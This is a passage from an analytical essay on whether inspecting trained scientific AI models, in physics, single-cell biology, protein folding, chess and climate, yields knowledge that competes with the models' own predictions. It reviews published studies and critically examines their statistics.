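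The model also predicted more accurately by using an ellipse, because noise affects an ellipse fitted to many points less than a force estimated from two. The most accurate predictor therefore may not contain the deepest explanation. A team that chose its model by accuracy would have chosen the one that had learned Kepler's ellipses. But an astronomer before Kepler who inspected that model and found that it kept track of an ellipse would still have made a great discovery.

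Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, and they simplified the problem to a single star of fixed mass. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes a change that requires less knowledge of the subject. It trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state, so that it learns a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. This might not lead the transformer to Newton's law, though, because a planet's position and velocity make up such a summary, but so does an ellipse together with the planet's place on it and direction of travel.

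### Energy in pendulums, stars and proteins

A researcher can sometimes find a physical quantity in a model without supplying examples of it. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained three copies of a video-predicting model on clips of a frictionless pendulum. He then searched their internal activity for a quantity that stays constant within each clip but differs between clips, by making this ratio as small as possible:

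ratio = average variance within a clip / total variance

In all three models, the quantity he found had a correlation of about 0.97 with the pendulum's energy. He used the true energy only to check the result. When he trained models on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy, the same search found nothing comparable.

The models seem to depend on this quantity. It began to drift when they predicted many frames ahead without seeing new ones, and their predictions became about 3 percent more accurate when Bao corrected the drift. Random corrections of the same kind usually made the predictions much worse, though in one of the three models a few worked better than the real correction.

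A high correlation in a probe does not by itself show that a model learned anything in training. As a control, Bao ran the same search on six untrained networks, and in one of them the result had a correlation of 0.908 with energy. A swinging pendulum has so few moving parts that almost any network that retains its position and speed will contain something resembling energy. The same caution applies to the 0.91 that Internò and colleagues report for force, although that figure comes from a different system and the two aren't directly comparable.

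Internò and colleagues also tested models that predict how gas moves. From a model of a turbulent layer of gas, they recovered the formula E ≈ 1.48 × P for internal energy, where P is pressure and the correct factor is 1.5. Pressure was one of the model's inputs, which makes this result less impressive. From a model of a red supergiant star, they recovered a similar formula with an extra term for the gas's kinetic energy. The models of a supernova predicted poorly, and the probe found no sensible law in them.

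Energy is again the natural thing to look for in protein models, because a protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy. AlphaFold 2 might predict shapes by having learned roughly how energy depends on shape. Mehta's experiment fits this idea, because the contacts in ubiquitin broke in the order that laboratories had found. The direction for electric charge that Lu and colleagues found in folding models fits it too. But a good energy function could also be used to predict when a mutation makes a protein less stable, and AlphaFold 2 largely fails to predict that. It has probably learned some of the physics and relies on patterns in related protein sequences for much of the rest.

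### Genes that rise and fall together

The strongest evidence that a predictor can lack important knowledge comes from single-cell biology. Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off. Suppose that one factor, T, switches on genes A and B. Across many undisturbed cells, the activity of A and B will rise and fall together, which biologists call co-expression. Silencing T makes both genes less active, but silencing A has no effect on B. T's one-way control over A and B is called regulation. A model trained only to predict the activity of B can use A as well as T, so it can make good predictions without learning which of them controls B.

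*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* tested whether Geneformer and scGPT had learned gene regulation. Geneformer was trained on about 30 million cells and scGPT on about 33 million. The study used sparse autoencoders to split the activity in the models' 30 layers into more than 107,000 features. About 52 percent of Geneformer's features and 31 percent of scGPT's matched recorded biology, such as pathways and protein interactions.

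Geneformer also uses these features. When the study switched off 50 of them one at a time, switching off the typical feature changed the model's output for that feature's associated genes 2.36 times as much as for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was about 1, but that test used placeholder values for gene activity, so the result is not very informative.

The test for regulation used cells in which a laboratory had silenced one gene at a time. The study ran these cells through Geneformer and recorded which features became more or less active than in undisturbed cells. It then checked whether those features were associated with genes that the silenced gene is known to control. Of 100 silenced genes, 92 changed at least one feature. But 48 of the 100 were transcription factors with known targets, and only 3 of those, about 6 percent, changed features that matched the targets. The study had set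 30 percent as its standard for success.

One possible reason that only 3 transcription factors passed was that the autoencoders had been trained on a single type of cell, in which many transcription factors do little. The study therefore tested new autoencoders trained on immune, kidney and lung cells as well. With these, 5 of the 48 factors passed, but none of the original 3 did, which looks more like chance than improvement. The study concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself.

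That may be too confident. The list of known targets is incomplete, and each silenced gene changed only about 2.5 features on average, which left few chances for a match. The study did not run this test on scGPT. Evidence that does not depend on sparse autoencoders is therefore useful.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

A model that had learned gene regulation should predict what happens when researchers switch a gene off. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested seven deep-learning models on this task, and they did no better than deliberately simple methods. scGPT's prediction for most genes was the same whichever gene the researchers had changed. *Systema* also found that simple averages did about as well as scGPT and two other models across ten data sets.

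In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' test, only a linear model first trained on the results of switching off genes in another type of cell consistently beat the other approaches. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped very little. If that is generally true, biologists need different data more than larger models.

But data on switched-off genes do not guarantee that a model learns gene regulation. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models trained on such data, measuring accuracy as the correlation between predicted and observed changes in gene activity. Each model scored within 0.04 of a linear regression given the same inputs.

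The group examined the models' internal workings to find out why. An early layer of each model adds nearly the same signal to every cell. In two of the three models, reducing that signal to its single main component caused almost no loss of accuracy. The signals for different genes vary within a small set of directions that depends on the genes in the training data. The models therefore do well when a gene's effects resemble those of a gene in that data. They accurately predicted the effects of silencing RPL6, because it helps to build ribosomes and the training data included other ribosomal genes. They did poorly on SNAPC5, which has no close match. Across all genes without a close match, average accuracy dropped to between 0.07 and 0.14, below that of the linear regressions.

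In this case, inspecting the model revealed no new biology, but Zhang and colleagues found that they could use a prediction's distance from the nearest response in the training data to estimate how much to trust it. A biologist can use this estimate to decide which predictions are worth testing in an experiment.

The result of such comparisons also depends on what researchers measure. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on cells from people who were not in the training data, and all nine models' predictions had correlations above 0.9 with the measured response. But their lists of the 50 most affected genes had an overlap score of only about 0.35 with the real lists. A biologist looking for a drug target needs the list, so the high correlation would not help her much.

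### Building explanations in during training

In *From Observation to Insight*, published in July 2026, Ingmar Posner, Anson Lei and Bernhard Schölkopf use the orbit and single-cell results to argue that inspecting a model after training is too late. They say training for prediction does not push a model to organise what it learns as a scientist would, so inspecting it can show people how the model works without showing them how the world works. They want developers to build explanatory structure into models during training.

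The proposed design, called a mechanistic world model, would learn variables, such as mass and distance, and mechanisms that connect them. A gravity mechanism, for example, would calculate the force between two objects from their masses and the distance between them. The model would reuse this mechanism for a moon and its planet instead of learning that case separately. Training would still reward accurate predictions, but it would also favour a small number of simple mechanisms that apply in many situations.

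This is a proposal, and Posner and colleagues acknowledge that the most similar methods have had limited success. Methods for learning causal variables work mostly on artificial data, and methods that search for equations have mostly rediscovered known laws. Posner and colleagues also leave open whether larger predictors would learn mechanisms without being specially designed to do so.

The orbit experiment supports their view less than they suggest, because Internò and colleagues could read much of the force from an ordinary predictor. Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence for it, because the force became clear only after the training changed. But limiting a transformer to two positions is a much smaller change than designing a new kind of model.

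A defender of inspection might also reply that a model can be useful without being right about the mechanism. Breiman's random forest contained no theory of hepatitis, yet it pointed to a variable that the regression had ranked low. Similarly, a Geneformer feature might group a little-studied gene with genes that repair DNA. The grouping wouldn't establish a causal relationship between the genes, but it would give a biologist a reason to test for one by silencing the little-studied gene.

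This is a good reply if the model points to something that simpler methods would miss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate genes affect a disease and a laboratory can test 50. Choosing at random would find at least one of the 10 about 40 percent of the time. If a simple table of correlations leads the laboratory to 3 of the 10 genes and the model's features lead it to 4, inspecting the model has added one gene. In earlier tests of Geneformer and scGPT, researchers tried to infer links between genes from the models' attention, but simple facts about individual genes predicted regulation better than those links did.

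### If the knowledge is missing

A drug company that has good tools for inspecting its model but doesn't use them may think that understanding is worth little (a low U), as the competitiveness explanation holds. Or it may value understanding highly but doubt that its model contains any (a low k). These two cases are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the company pays for understanding from other sources, such as laboratory studies of how a disease develops.

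If the models contain little knowledge worth extracting, better tools would increase inspection only for a while, even if poor tools are what hold scientists back now. Scientists would try the new tools, find little and stop. Before concluding that the knowledge was absent, they would need to rule out that the tools had missed it, which is difficult with sparse autoencoders because these can miss most of what a model has learned. Prediction tests help because if a model can't predict what happens when a gene is switched off, there is little reason to expect better tools to find knowledge of gene regulation in it.

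Larger rewards wouldn't help much either, because a funder that paid people to search existing single-cell models for gene regulation would probably get a series of negative results. The funder could do more by paying laboratories to switch off a wider variety of genes and researchers to train new models on the data. If the new models were less accurate, as the orbit model was when its input was limited to two positions, biologists could keep the old ones for prediction and study the new ones.

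Protein models may need less of this help. Enormous numbers of mutations have occurred during evolution, and these models train on sequences from the organisms that survived. Single-cell models trained on undisturbed cells have no comparable record of what happens when something changes.

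## Whether extracted knowledge holds up against the predictor

If the competitiveness explanation is right, even new knowledge extracted from a predictor will be of little use to people who can simply run the predictor. Researchers can test part of this claim by turning the knowledge into a short formula or a small model and comparing its predictions with the original predictor's.

If a short version of what a model has learned predicts about as well as the model, scientists have good reason to look for one, since it is easier to check and teaches them something. Weak tools or poor rewards would then better explain why so few scientists look. If the short version predicts much worse, it becomes more plausible that few look because extracted knowledge can't compete with the model, at least where people mainly want accuracy.

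A short version of the predictor should match it closely, work on new data, and beat simple methods that someone could have tried without inspecting the predictor. If it only restates what scientists already knew, they have gained only a smaller model.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

One medical example is *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which Goodfire released in January 2026 with Prima Mente, a company that uses AI to study brain diseases. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it on human DNA, including data on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active.

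Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente used Pleiades to process fragments from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and trained a second network on the results to recognise the patients.

Goodfire first used probes, which could recover a fragment's methylation and length from Pleiades' last layer, but less about where in the genome the fragment came from. Probes can't show which information the diagnosis relies on, so Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

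Fragment length reflects how cells pack their DNA. DNA in a cell winds around spools of protein, and a spool together with its DNA is called a nucleosome. The DNA in a nucleosome's core is 147 base pairs (the units of DNA) long. A common fragment in the blood is 167 base pairs long, which is the length of a core plus the link to the next one. Unusually short fragments may therefore be a sign that something has disturbed this packing.

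The team then built a model that did not use Pleiades. They chose seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, and calculated each one in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They resampled the training group 100 times and kept the 11 measurements that proved useful in at least 90 of the samples. They then used these 11 in a logistic regression.

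The team tested it on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They scored it by AUROC (the AUC mentioned earlier), which here is the chance that the test ranks a random patient above a random person without the disease. Guessing would score 0.5. For comparison, the team put other kinds of measurement through the same selection process.

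| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are very wide because the sample has only 25 people. Suppose 12 of them had Alzheimer's. The AUROC then depends on 12 × 13 = 156 pairs, each made up of one patient and one person without the disease, and each patient appears in 13 of them. If a single patient moved from the highest risk score to the lowest, the AUROC would fall by 13/156, or about 0.08. That is more than the difference between 0.78 and 0.84, so we can't tell whether the combined test is better. The advantage of fragment length over methylation is nearly three times as large as that 0.08 drop, which makes it more convincing but far from certain.

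### How the short test compares with Pleiades

Goodfire doesn't report how the full Pleiades model scored on the same 25 people, which is the comparison that matters most here. The nearest figure is an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.83 for the full model, which the newsletter Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* takes from the original Pleiades preprint without stating that the people were the same. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported an 89 percent success rate for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's together, but this isn't an AUROC and can't be compared with the other figures. The 11 measurements may do as well as Pleiades or clearly worse. The intervals are so wide that even a score for Pleiades on those 25 people would probably not have shown which.

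It is also unclear how much the inspection contributed. The logistic regression learned from the patients' diagnoses, not from Pleiades' answers, so it isn't a copy of the model. Inspecting Pleiades pointed Goodfire to the sizes of DNA fragments, a way of choosing where to look that Goodfire calls "hypothesis triage". *Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (2026) describes several cancer tests that already use fragment sizes. According to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried this for Alzheimer's, so the finding seems to be new for the disease. But a researcher who knew the cancer work could have tested the same idea on the same blood samples without any neural network.

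Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. If a clinic had stored patients' blood for longer than everyone else's, that alone could have made the fragments differ. The result on the second group makes this less likely, since the same accident would have had to happen twice. The team also tried its final test on a Parkinson's data set, where it scored 0.51. They take this to suggest that the test detects something specific to Alzheimer's, though a test that failed on unfamiliar data would have scored the same.

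Both companies benefit from a good result, because Goodfire sells model inspection to Prima Mente, which wants to sell diagnostics. Goodfire says the markers are still undergoing experimental validation. For now, they are a promising lead, found partly through inspection, but weak evidence about whether a short account can predict as well as a large model.

### An algorithm taken out of scGPT

*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (Kendiukhov, 2026) makes a much more thorough comparison. scGPT, the single-cell model from the previous section, may have learned little about which genes control which, but it could still have learned how cell types are related. Blood stem cells develop in stages into red cells, T cells, macrophages and others. Kendiukhov looked for this developmental tree in the model's internal representations and found that cell types close in development also lie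 close together there.

Kendiukhov then extracted the part of scGPT responsible. Each of the model's 96 attention heads contains a 1,200-by-1,200 table of weights, with one row and one column per gene in the analysis. He copied these tables and applied them to a cell's gene activity without running the rest of scGPT. A small trained component reduced the result to 10 numbers, and an even simpler one used those numbers to identify the cell.

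The small component was trained on a standard family tree of blood cells to place two cell types further apart the more developmental steps separated them. Some of the knowledge in the extracted algorithm therefore came from textbooks. The branches it recovered also match what biologists already believed, so only the method is new.

The algorithm did best at putting cells in order of development. Its order had a correlation of 0.439 with the known order (ignoring whether it ran forwards or backwards), compared with 0.331 for Palantir, the best of the established methods. It also distinguished two kinds of T cell with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.849 for the best established method. But other methods did better on three of the benchmark's seven measures, and on one of those the best method was to use the raw gene activity. The 88 rounds of testing also drew on only 15 donors, so they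 are not fully independent.

Kendiukhov also compared the extracted algorithm with scGPT by training a three-layer network to classify cells from scGPT's summary of each cell. The algorithm was significantly better on six of eight measures, and the whole test took about 3.4 minutes instead of 118.

One likely reason the extracted algorithm beat the whole model is that it used the family tree, while the three-layer network had only a general-purpose summary. scGPT's weights also stayed fixed, and training all of them on the task might give a better result. The comparison therefore shows only that the algorithm beats one common way of using scGPT.

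### What happened when he made it readable

The first version of the algorithm combined several heads and was 17.5 megabytes. Kendiukhov found that a single head, at 5.9 megabytes, did about as well on all eight measures. But that head is still a table of 1.44 million numbers, and a biologist can't learn much by reading it.

He therefore compressed it further. A 0.73-megabyte approximation was significantly worse on five of the eight measures, and a 0.37-megabyte one on six. The most readable version had 16 factors, each of which read from 60 genes and wrote to 60 genes. It was significantly worse on seven measures and about as accurate as the ordinary methods the full algorithm had competed with.

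Biologists can interpret some of these factors. In the 0.73-megabyte version, one separates B cells from T cells and another separates macrophages and their relatives from granulocytes, a different group of white blood cells. When Kendiukhov removed factors one at a time, the four most important accounted for 66 percent of the accuracy lost. But those four weren't enough on their own, and the score for assigning cells to the right branch fell from 0.820 to 0.572 when he kept only them.

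The extracted algorithm can compete with scGPT, but only in a form that people can't understand. That form, a 5.9-megabyte table, is still useful to a laboratory that wants to sort cells quickly. Anyone who hoped to learn how blood develops would want the version with 16 factors, which has lost the advantage that made the algorithm worth extracting. This is the result to expect if the competitiveness explanation is right for this task.

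### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Knowledge can also be useful without a formula if learning it helps people perform better. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It isn't a predictor in the sense used here, because it chooses moves, but chess is a useful test because people have studied it for centuries and their skill is easy to measure.

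AlphaZero plans by comparing possible sequences of moves. The researchers took a sequence it selected and one it rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity after each move, z⁺ for the selected sequence and z⁻ for the rejected one. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that v · z⁺ was higher than v · z⁻ at every step. Such a list represents something the selected sequence has more of, which the researchers called a concept. They could find a concept without knowing beforehand what it meant.

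The researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by checking whether examples of the concept helped it solve new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. They also dropped concepts that could be described as well with patterns from human games as with patterns from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 concepts would survive both stages.

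Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. All four improved. One went from 0 correct answers out of 12 to 5, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47 percent afterward.

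These are large gains for players already among the best in the world, but there are reasons for caution. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on 8, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because gains and losses this uneven give a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation.

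The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural". In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness in front of the opponent's king, which later made it worth giving up the queen for two lesser pieces. Chess players are familiar with both provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, so the novelty was in combining them. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common, and the players seem to have learned something that neither they nor the researchers could fully put into words.

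After the lesson, the grandmasters still missed about half of the moves that AlphaZero found. A move counted as correct only if AlphaZero had chosen it, so AlphaZero would have scored 100 percent by definition. The lesson is useful to a player who isn't allowed a computer, but anyone who just wants the best move is still better off using AlphaZero.

A study of a different chess network suggests why the gap is hard to close. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers that make it play so well. If other strong models are like this, the knowledge that matters most for their performance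 will tend to be the hardest to express in human terms.

### Equations for waves and rain

Short accounts have done much better in the physical sciences, where researchers can often replace a network with an equation. Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum did this for rogue waves in *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model* (2023). A rogue wave is more than twice as high as the significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. They had over 700 years of recordings from 158 buoys, and the data set they used contained more than 100,000 rogue waves.

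The researchers listed the conditions that theory suggested might cause rogue waves, such as wave steepness and water depth, and trained 24 networks on different combinations of them. To test more than accuracy, they then retrained each network on parts of the data, such as only shallow water or only winter, and checked whether its predictions changed. The predictions should stay similar if the network has learned real causes, but will change if it relies on coincidences that differ between parts of the data.

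The more complex networks predicted better but were less consistent. Häfner and colleagues therefore compromised on a network with only five inputs, which was still among the five most accurate on held-back data. They then used symbolic regression, the search for a short formula, to turn that network into an equation. The equation kept the network's predictive ability and beat current theory on unseen waves. It combines effects oceanographers already knew about, but suggests new things about how much each one matters in the real ocean.

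Ferretti, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation*, faced a harder problem, because rainfall depends on the state of the air at many heights. They used three properties at 11 heights, which gives 33 numbers, and symbolic regression becomes hopelessly slow with so many inputs. Their solution was to have a neural network learn a weighted average for each property:

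feature = k₁ × φ₁ + k₂ × φ₂ + … + k₁₁ × φ₁₁

Here φ₁ is the value at the first height, k₁ is the weight the network gives it, and the weights (once adjusted for the thickness of each layer) add up to 1. For example, with three heights, humidities of 90, 70 and 40 percent and weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would give 18 + 21 + 20 = 59 percent. Averaging this way reduced the 33 numbers to 3, so symbolic regression could search for an equation linking them and a few surface conditions to rainfall.

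The team fitted its equations to summers up to 2017 and tested them on 2018 to 2020. The best equation kept about 85 percent of the neural network's skill with about a thousandth as many parameters. It also explained 1.5 times as much of the variation in rainfall as a standard formula that meteorologists use. That formula adds the effects of moisture and of instability, the tendency of air to rise. In the new equations, rainfall depends mainly on whichever of the two is stronger. Meteorologists can test this relationship, which they could not have learned from a rainfall forecast alone.

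The equation is a limited guide to real rain. The rainfall figures came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that calculates rainfall with a model, so the equation partly describes how that model produces rain. The team also measured the air and the rain over the same three hours, and rain changes the air it falls through. As Ferretti and colleagues point out, the equations therefore don't show what causes what.

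A forecaster can keep using the network for forecasts, since switching to the equation would lose 15 percent of the network's skill, and use the equation to improve the theory. In both studies, the fair comparison for the equation is the theory scientists had before, which it outperformed.

### When a short account is enough

The physical examples worked because the outcome depended on a few quantities and researchers had found the right ones. For rogue waves, five conditions accounted for most of what the network could learn. In the extreme case, the true law is itself short. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) used neural networks to recover all 120 equations in a standard physics benchmark from data without noise. But every problem in the benchmark had a short answer, and there is no guarantee that problems in biology do.

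A short account can also do well when data are scarce. *VERaiPHY* (2026), discussing machine learning in physics, notes that a formula has little capacity to memorise chance patterns in the data, so it may work better than a network in unfamiliar conditions. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) similarly says formulas should help when there is too little training data. The classifier built on Pleiades had only 81 people to learn from and could not make much use of its extra complexity, which may be why 11 measurements approached its performance.

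Fragment length might replace Pleiades for diagnosing Alzheimer's, probably in part because this is one narrow use of a very broad model. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Pleiades beat the smaller ones on every genomic annotation task tested. Fragment length can't replace the model for those tasks.

Short explanations of what a model has learned predict poorly when the model's accuracy comes from many small contributions, as it seems to in chess and in sorting blood cells. Protein folding is probably similar. Inspecting AlphaFold 2 might reveal a principle that chemists can use, but is unlikely to reveal a formula that predicts the structures. The competitiveness explanation is therefore stronger for protein structures than for waves or weather, where a good equation can be useful even if it is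 less accurate than the network.

These cases probably make extraction look easier than it is, because researchers tend to publish the attempts that work, and most failures may go unreported. Kendiukhov is unusually open about failures. An automated search rejected dozens of ideas about scGPT before the family tree of blood cells passed its tests, and even that failed on a small set of lung data. Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all of their concepts before showing any to grandmasters.

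A fairer estimate would require a team to choose, say, 20 widely used predictors in advance, spend equal effort inspecting each, and publish all 20 results. The team would have to test each short account on new data against both the original predictor and the best simple method. Until someone does this, the successes show that extracted knowledge can sometimes compete with the predictor, but not how often scientists should expect it to.

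## Whether inspection followed new tools or new rewards

Better tools and more money for inspection arrived at almost the same time. Simon and Zou applied sparse autoencoders to a protein model in 2024, and Goodfire announced a $50 million investment the following year, so either could have caused any increase in inspection since then. We can learn more from cases where one arrived without the other, and from older cases, where scientists had neither.

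### How long each model waited

The table shows roughly how long five well-known models were public before researchers studied their internals in some depth. The threshold for "in some depth" is a judgement, and smaller studies of some of these models came earlier.

| Model | Release | Detailed study | Gap | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | November 2021 | 4 years | Probes |
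| AlphaFold 2 | July 2021 | 2026 | 5 years | Swapping internal activity, blurring weights |
| ESM-2 | 2022 | 2024 | 2 years | Sparse autoencoders |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | Probes, swapping internal activity |
| Evo 2 | 2025 | 2025 | Under 1 year | Sparse autoencoders |

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) but did not release the program. But from 2018 anyone could download Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that used a similar method. *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* (Doknjas, 2022) says top players began using such engines widely in 2019.

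McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues then used probes to look for human chess ideas in the network (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). They could read many of these ideas more accurately from the network's internal activity than from its input. Early in training, AlphaZero judged a position mainly by which pieces each side had, and king safety became important only later. Been Kim, a member of the team, had published this kind of probe with other colleagues in 2018, so the tool existed for most of the four years, and outsiders could have tried it on Leela.

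The team treated the probes as a preliminary check. If the network had shared nothing with human chess, a deeper study would probably have been wasted effort. Looking for ideas that chess players didn't already have took another two years and did need a new tool. For the grandmaster study, first released as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the researchers had to develop a method that covered AlphaZero's search through possible moves as well as its network.

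Chess players studied AlphaZero's games without waiting for new tools or rewards. In 2019 Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published *Game Changer*, a book about patterns in those games, such as AlphaZero's habit of advancing the pawns at the edge of the board. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, named AlphaZero as an inspiration for his play that year. A professional who finds a new idea can win games with it, so low rewards can't explain why players studied the games rather than the network. They were already learning a great deal from the games, which supports the competitiveness explanation, at least in chess, where the model's output itself contains many ideas.

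Researchers waited five years for a detailed study of AlphaFold 2. Jumper and colleagues published their short section on the network in July 2021. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) gave evidence that the model had learned an approximate energy function, which scores how physically plausible a shape is. Roney and Ovchinnikov think AlphaFold 2 uses related protein sequences to find the right region among the many possible shapes, and the energy function to judge what it finds there. They also showed that the learned function could be used to rank candidate structures by quality.

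In another early study, the OpenFold team trained its own version of AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind had released the finished weights but not the training code. The team examined what the model had learned at different points in training. The review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* describes how separate training runs went through similar stages, starting with a one-dimensional representation of the structure.

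Both of these early studies came out of building a predictor or finding a new use for one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this, because inspecting a model earns some of the reward for a measured task when it helps with that task. Studies that mainly taught people about folding came later, even when they needed no new tools and very little computing. For example, one of Mehta's runs on ubiquitin took about ten seconds on the faster of his two graphics cards.

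The study of AlphaFold 3 also relied on existing methods. In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) fitted linear probes at four points in the network and copied internal activity between proteins. When they removed the related sequences that AlphaFold 3 normally receives, its average accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model needed variety among the related sequences, and a few very distant relatives were enough. Feldman and Skolnick conclude that AlphaFold 3 works rather like a system for recognising known folds. This conclusion fits poorly with the idea that AlphaFold 2 learned an energy function, although Roney and Ovchinnikov would also expect a model to do badly without the sequences that guide its search.

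Feldman and Skolnick point out that such methods had already worked well on language models and protein sequence models, but that nobody had applied them systematically to structure predictors like AlphaFold 3. Those successes may explain the timing. A biologist in 2021 had little reason to expect that probing a folding model would be worth the effort. By 2026 she had seen the same methods produce results elsewhere, so her estimate of q, the chance of a finding, would have been higher. Outsiders also had less than two years to study AlphaFold 3, because DeepMind published it in May 2024 without its code, which it released that November.

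ESM-2 and ESMFold make a better comparison, because researchers at Meta introduced both in the same paper. ESMFold takes what ESM-2 has learned from protein sequences and adds a trunk that folds the protein. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, this lets ESMFold predict a structure without first lining up related sequences. Simon and Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2 in 2024, but *Structure, Not Sequence*, which applies them to ESMFold's trunk, dates from October 2026.

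The rewards for studying these two models can't have differed much, since the same journals would publish the results, but the work did differ. ESMFold's trunk keeps a record of every pair of amino acids, so a protein with 300 of them has 90,000 pair records, while ESM-2 has only 300 positions. The study found that this pair record is 91 percent geometric, and the researchers interpreted the features in bulk with a reasoning model, a kind of language model that didn't exist when ESMFold came out. The two-year difference is fairly good evidence that the difficulty of the work matters.

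The money and tools to inspect Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of organisms, became available at the same time. Its developers worked with Goodfire before its release in February 2025, and their first paper on the model described features found with a sparse autoencoder. It is harder to tell whether new tools or new rewards led to the inspection of scGPT, because its developers looked for gene networks in the model when they introduced it in 2023, well before anyone applied a sparse autoencoder to it.

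The gaps in the table shrink from four or five years to two or less, partly because the table includes only models that researchers have already inspected. As of December 2026, the gap for a model released in 2024 can't be more than three years. Suppose ten popular models came out in 2024 and researchers have inspected two of them, each after two years. The table would show only those two-year gaps, even if the other eight models went uninspected for another decade.

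Inspecting models has taken even longer to produce new knowledge. AlphaZero had been public for almost six years when Schut and colleagues reported teaching its ideas to grandmasters. Researchers studying protein-folding models have so far mostly rediscovered known chemistry or learned about the models themselves.

### What holds geoscientists back

Jesper Dramsch, Monique Kuglitsch and colleagues addressed the question more directly in a 2025 paper in *Nature Geoscience* by surveying researchers. They studied explainable AI (XAI), a broad term for methods, such as saliency maps, that show why a model gave a particular answer. Most of these methods explain single predictions and are older than sparse autoencoders.

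The paper's best-known result is that 25.5 percent of research papers mentioned AI but only 6.1 percent mentioned XAI, according to *Unlocking the black box* from ECMWF, the European weather centre where Dramsch works. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German institute where Kuglitsch works, describes the sample as 2.3 million abstracts of geoscience-related articles posted on the preprint archive arXiv between 2007 and 2022. That is hard to believe, because the entire archive, most of it physics, mathematics and computer science, held only a little over 2 million papers at the end of 2022. The 2.3 million is more likely to be the whole collection the researchers searched.

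The 6.1 percent could be a share of all the papers or only of those that mention AI. In the first case, about one AI paper in four also mentions XAI; in the second, one in sixteen does. ECMWF's wording suggests the first reading, which makes geoscientists look much less neglectful. On either reading, a mention in an abstract doesn't show that anyone used the method, and a researcher who used it as a routine check might not mention it there. The sample also ends in 2022, before sparse autoencoders became popular, so it can't show whether they made a difference.

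The survey is more useful for explaining the low figure. The researchers questioned people who had worked on AI for natural disasters through a group run by three United Nations agencies. Most of them used explainable AI, and their motives included gaining insights from data, winning users' trust and making their systems more efficient. Those who didn't use it cited the effort, time and resources it would take. In work on natural hazards and in surveying, people prioritized explanations only when paying users or funding agencies required them.

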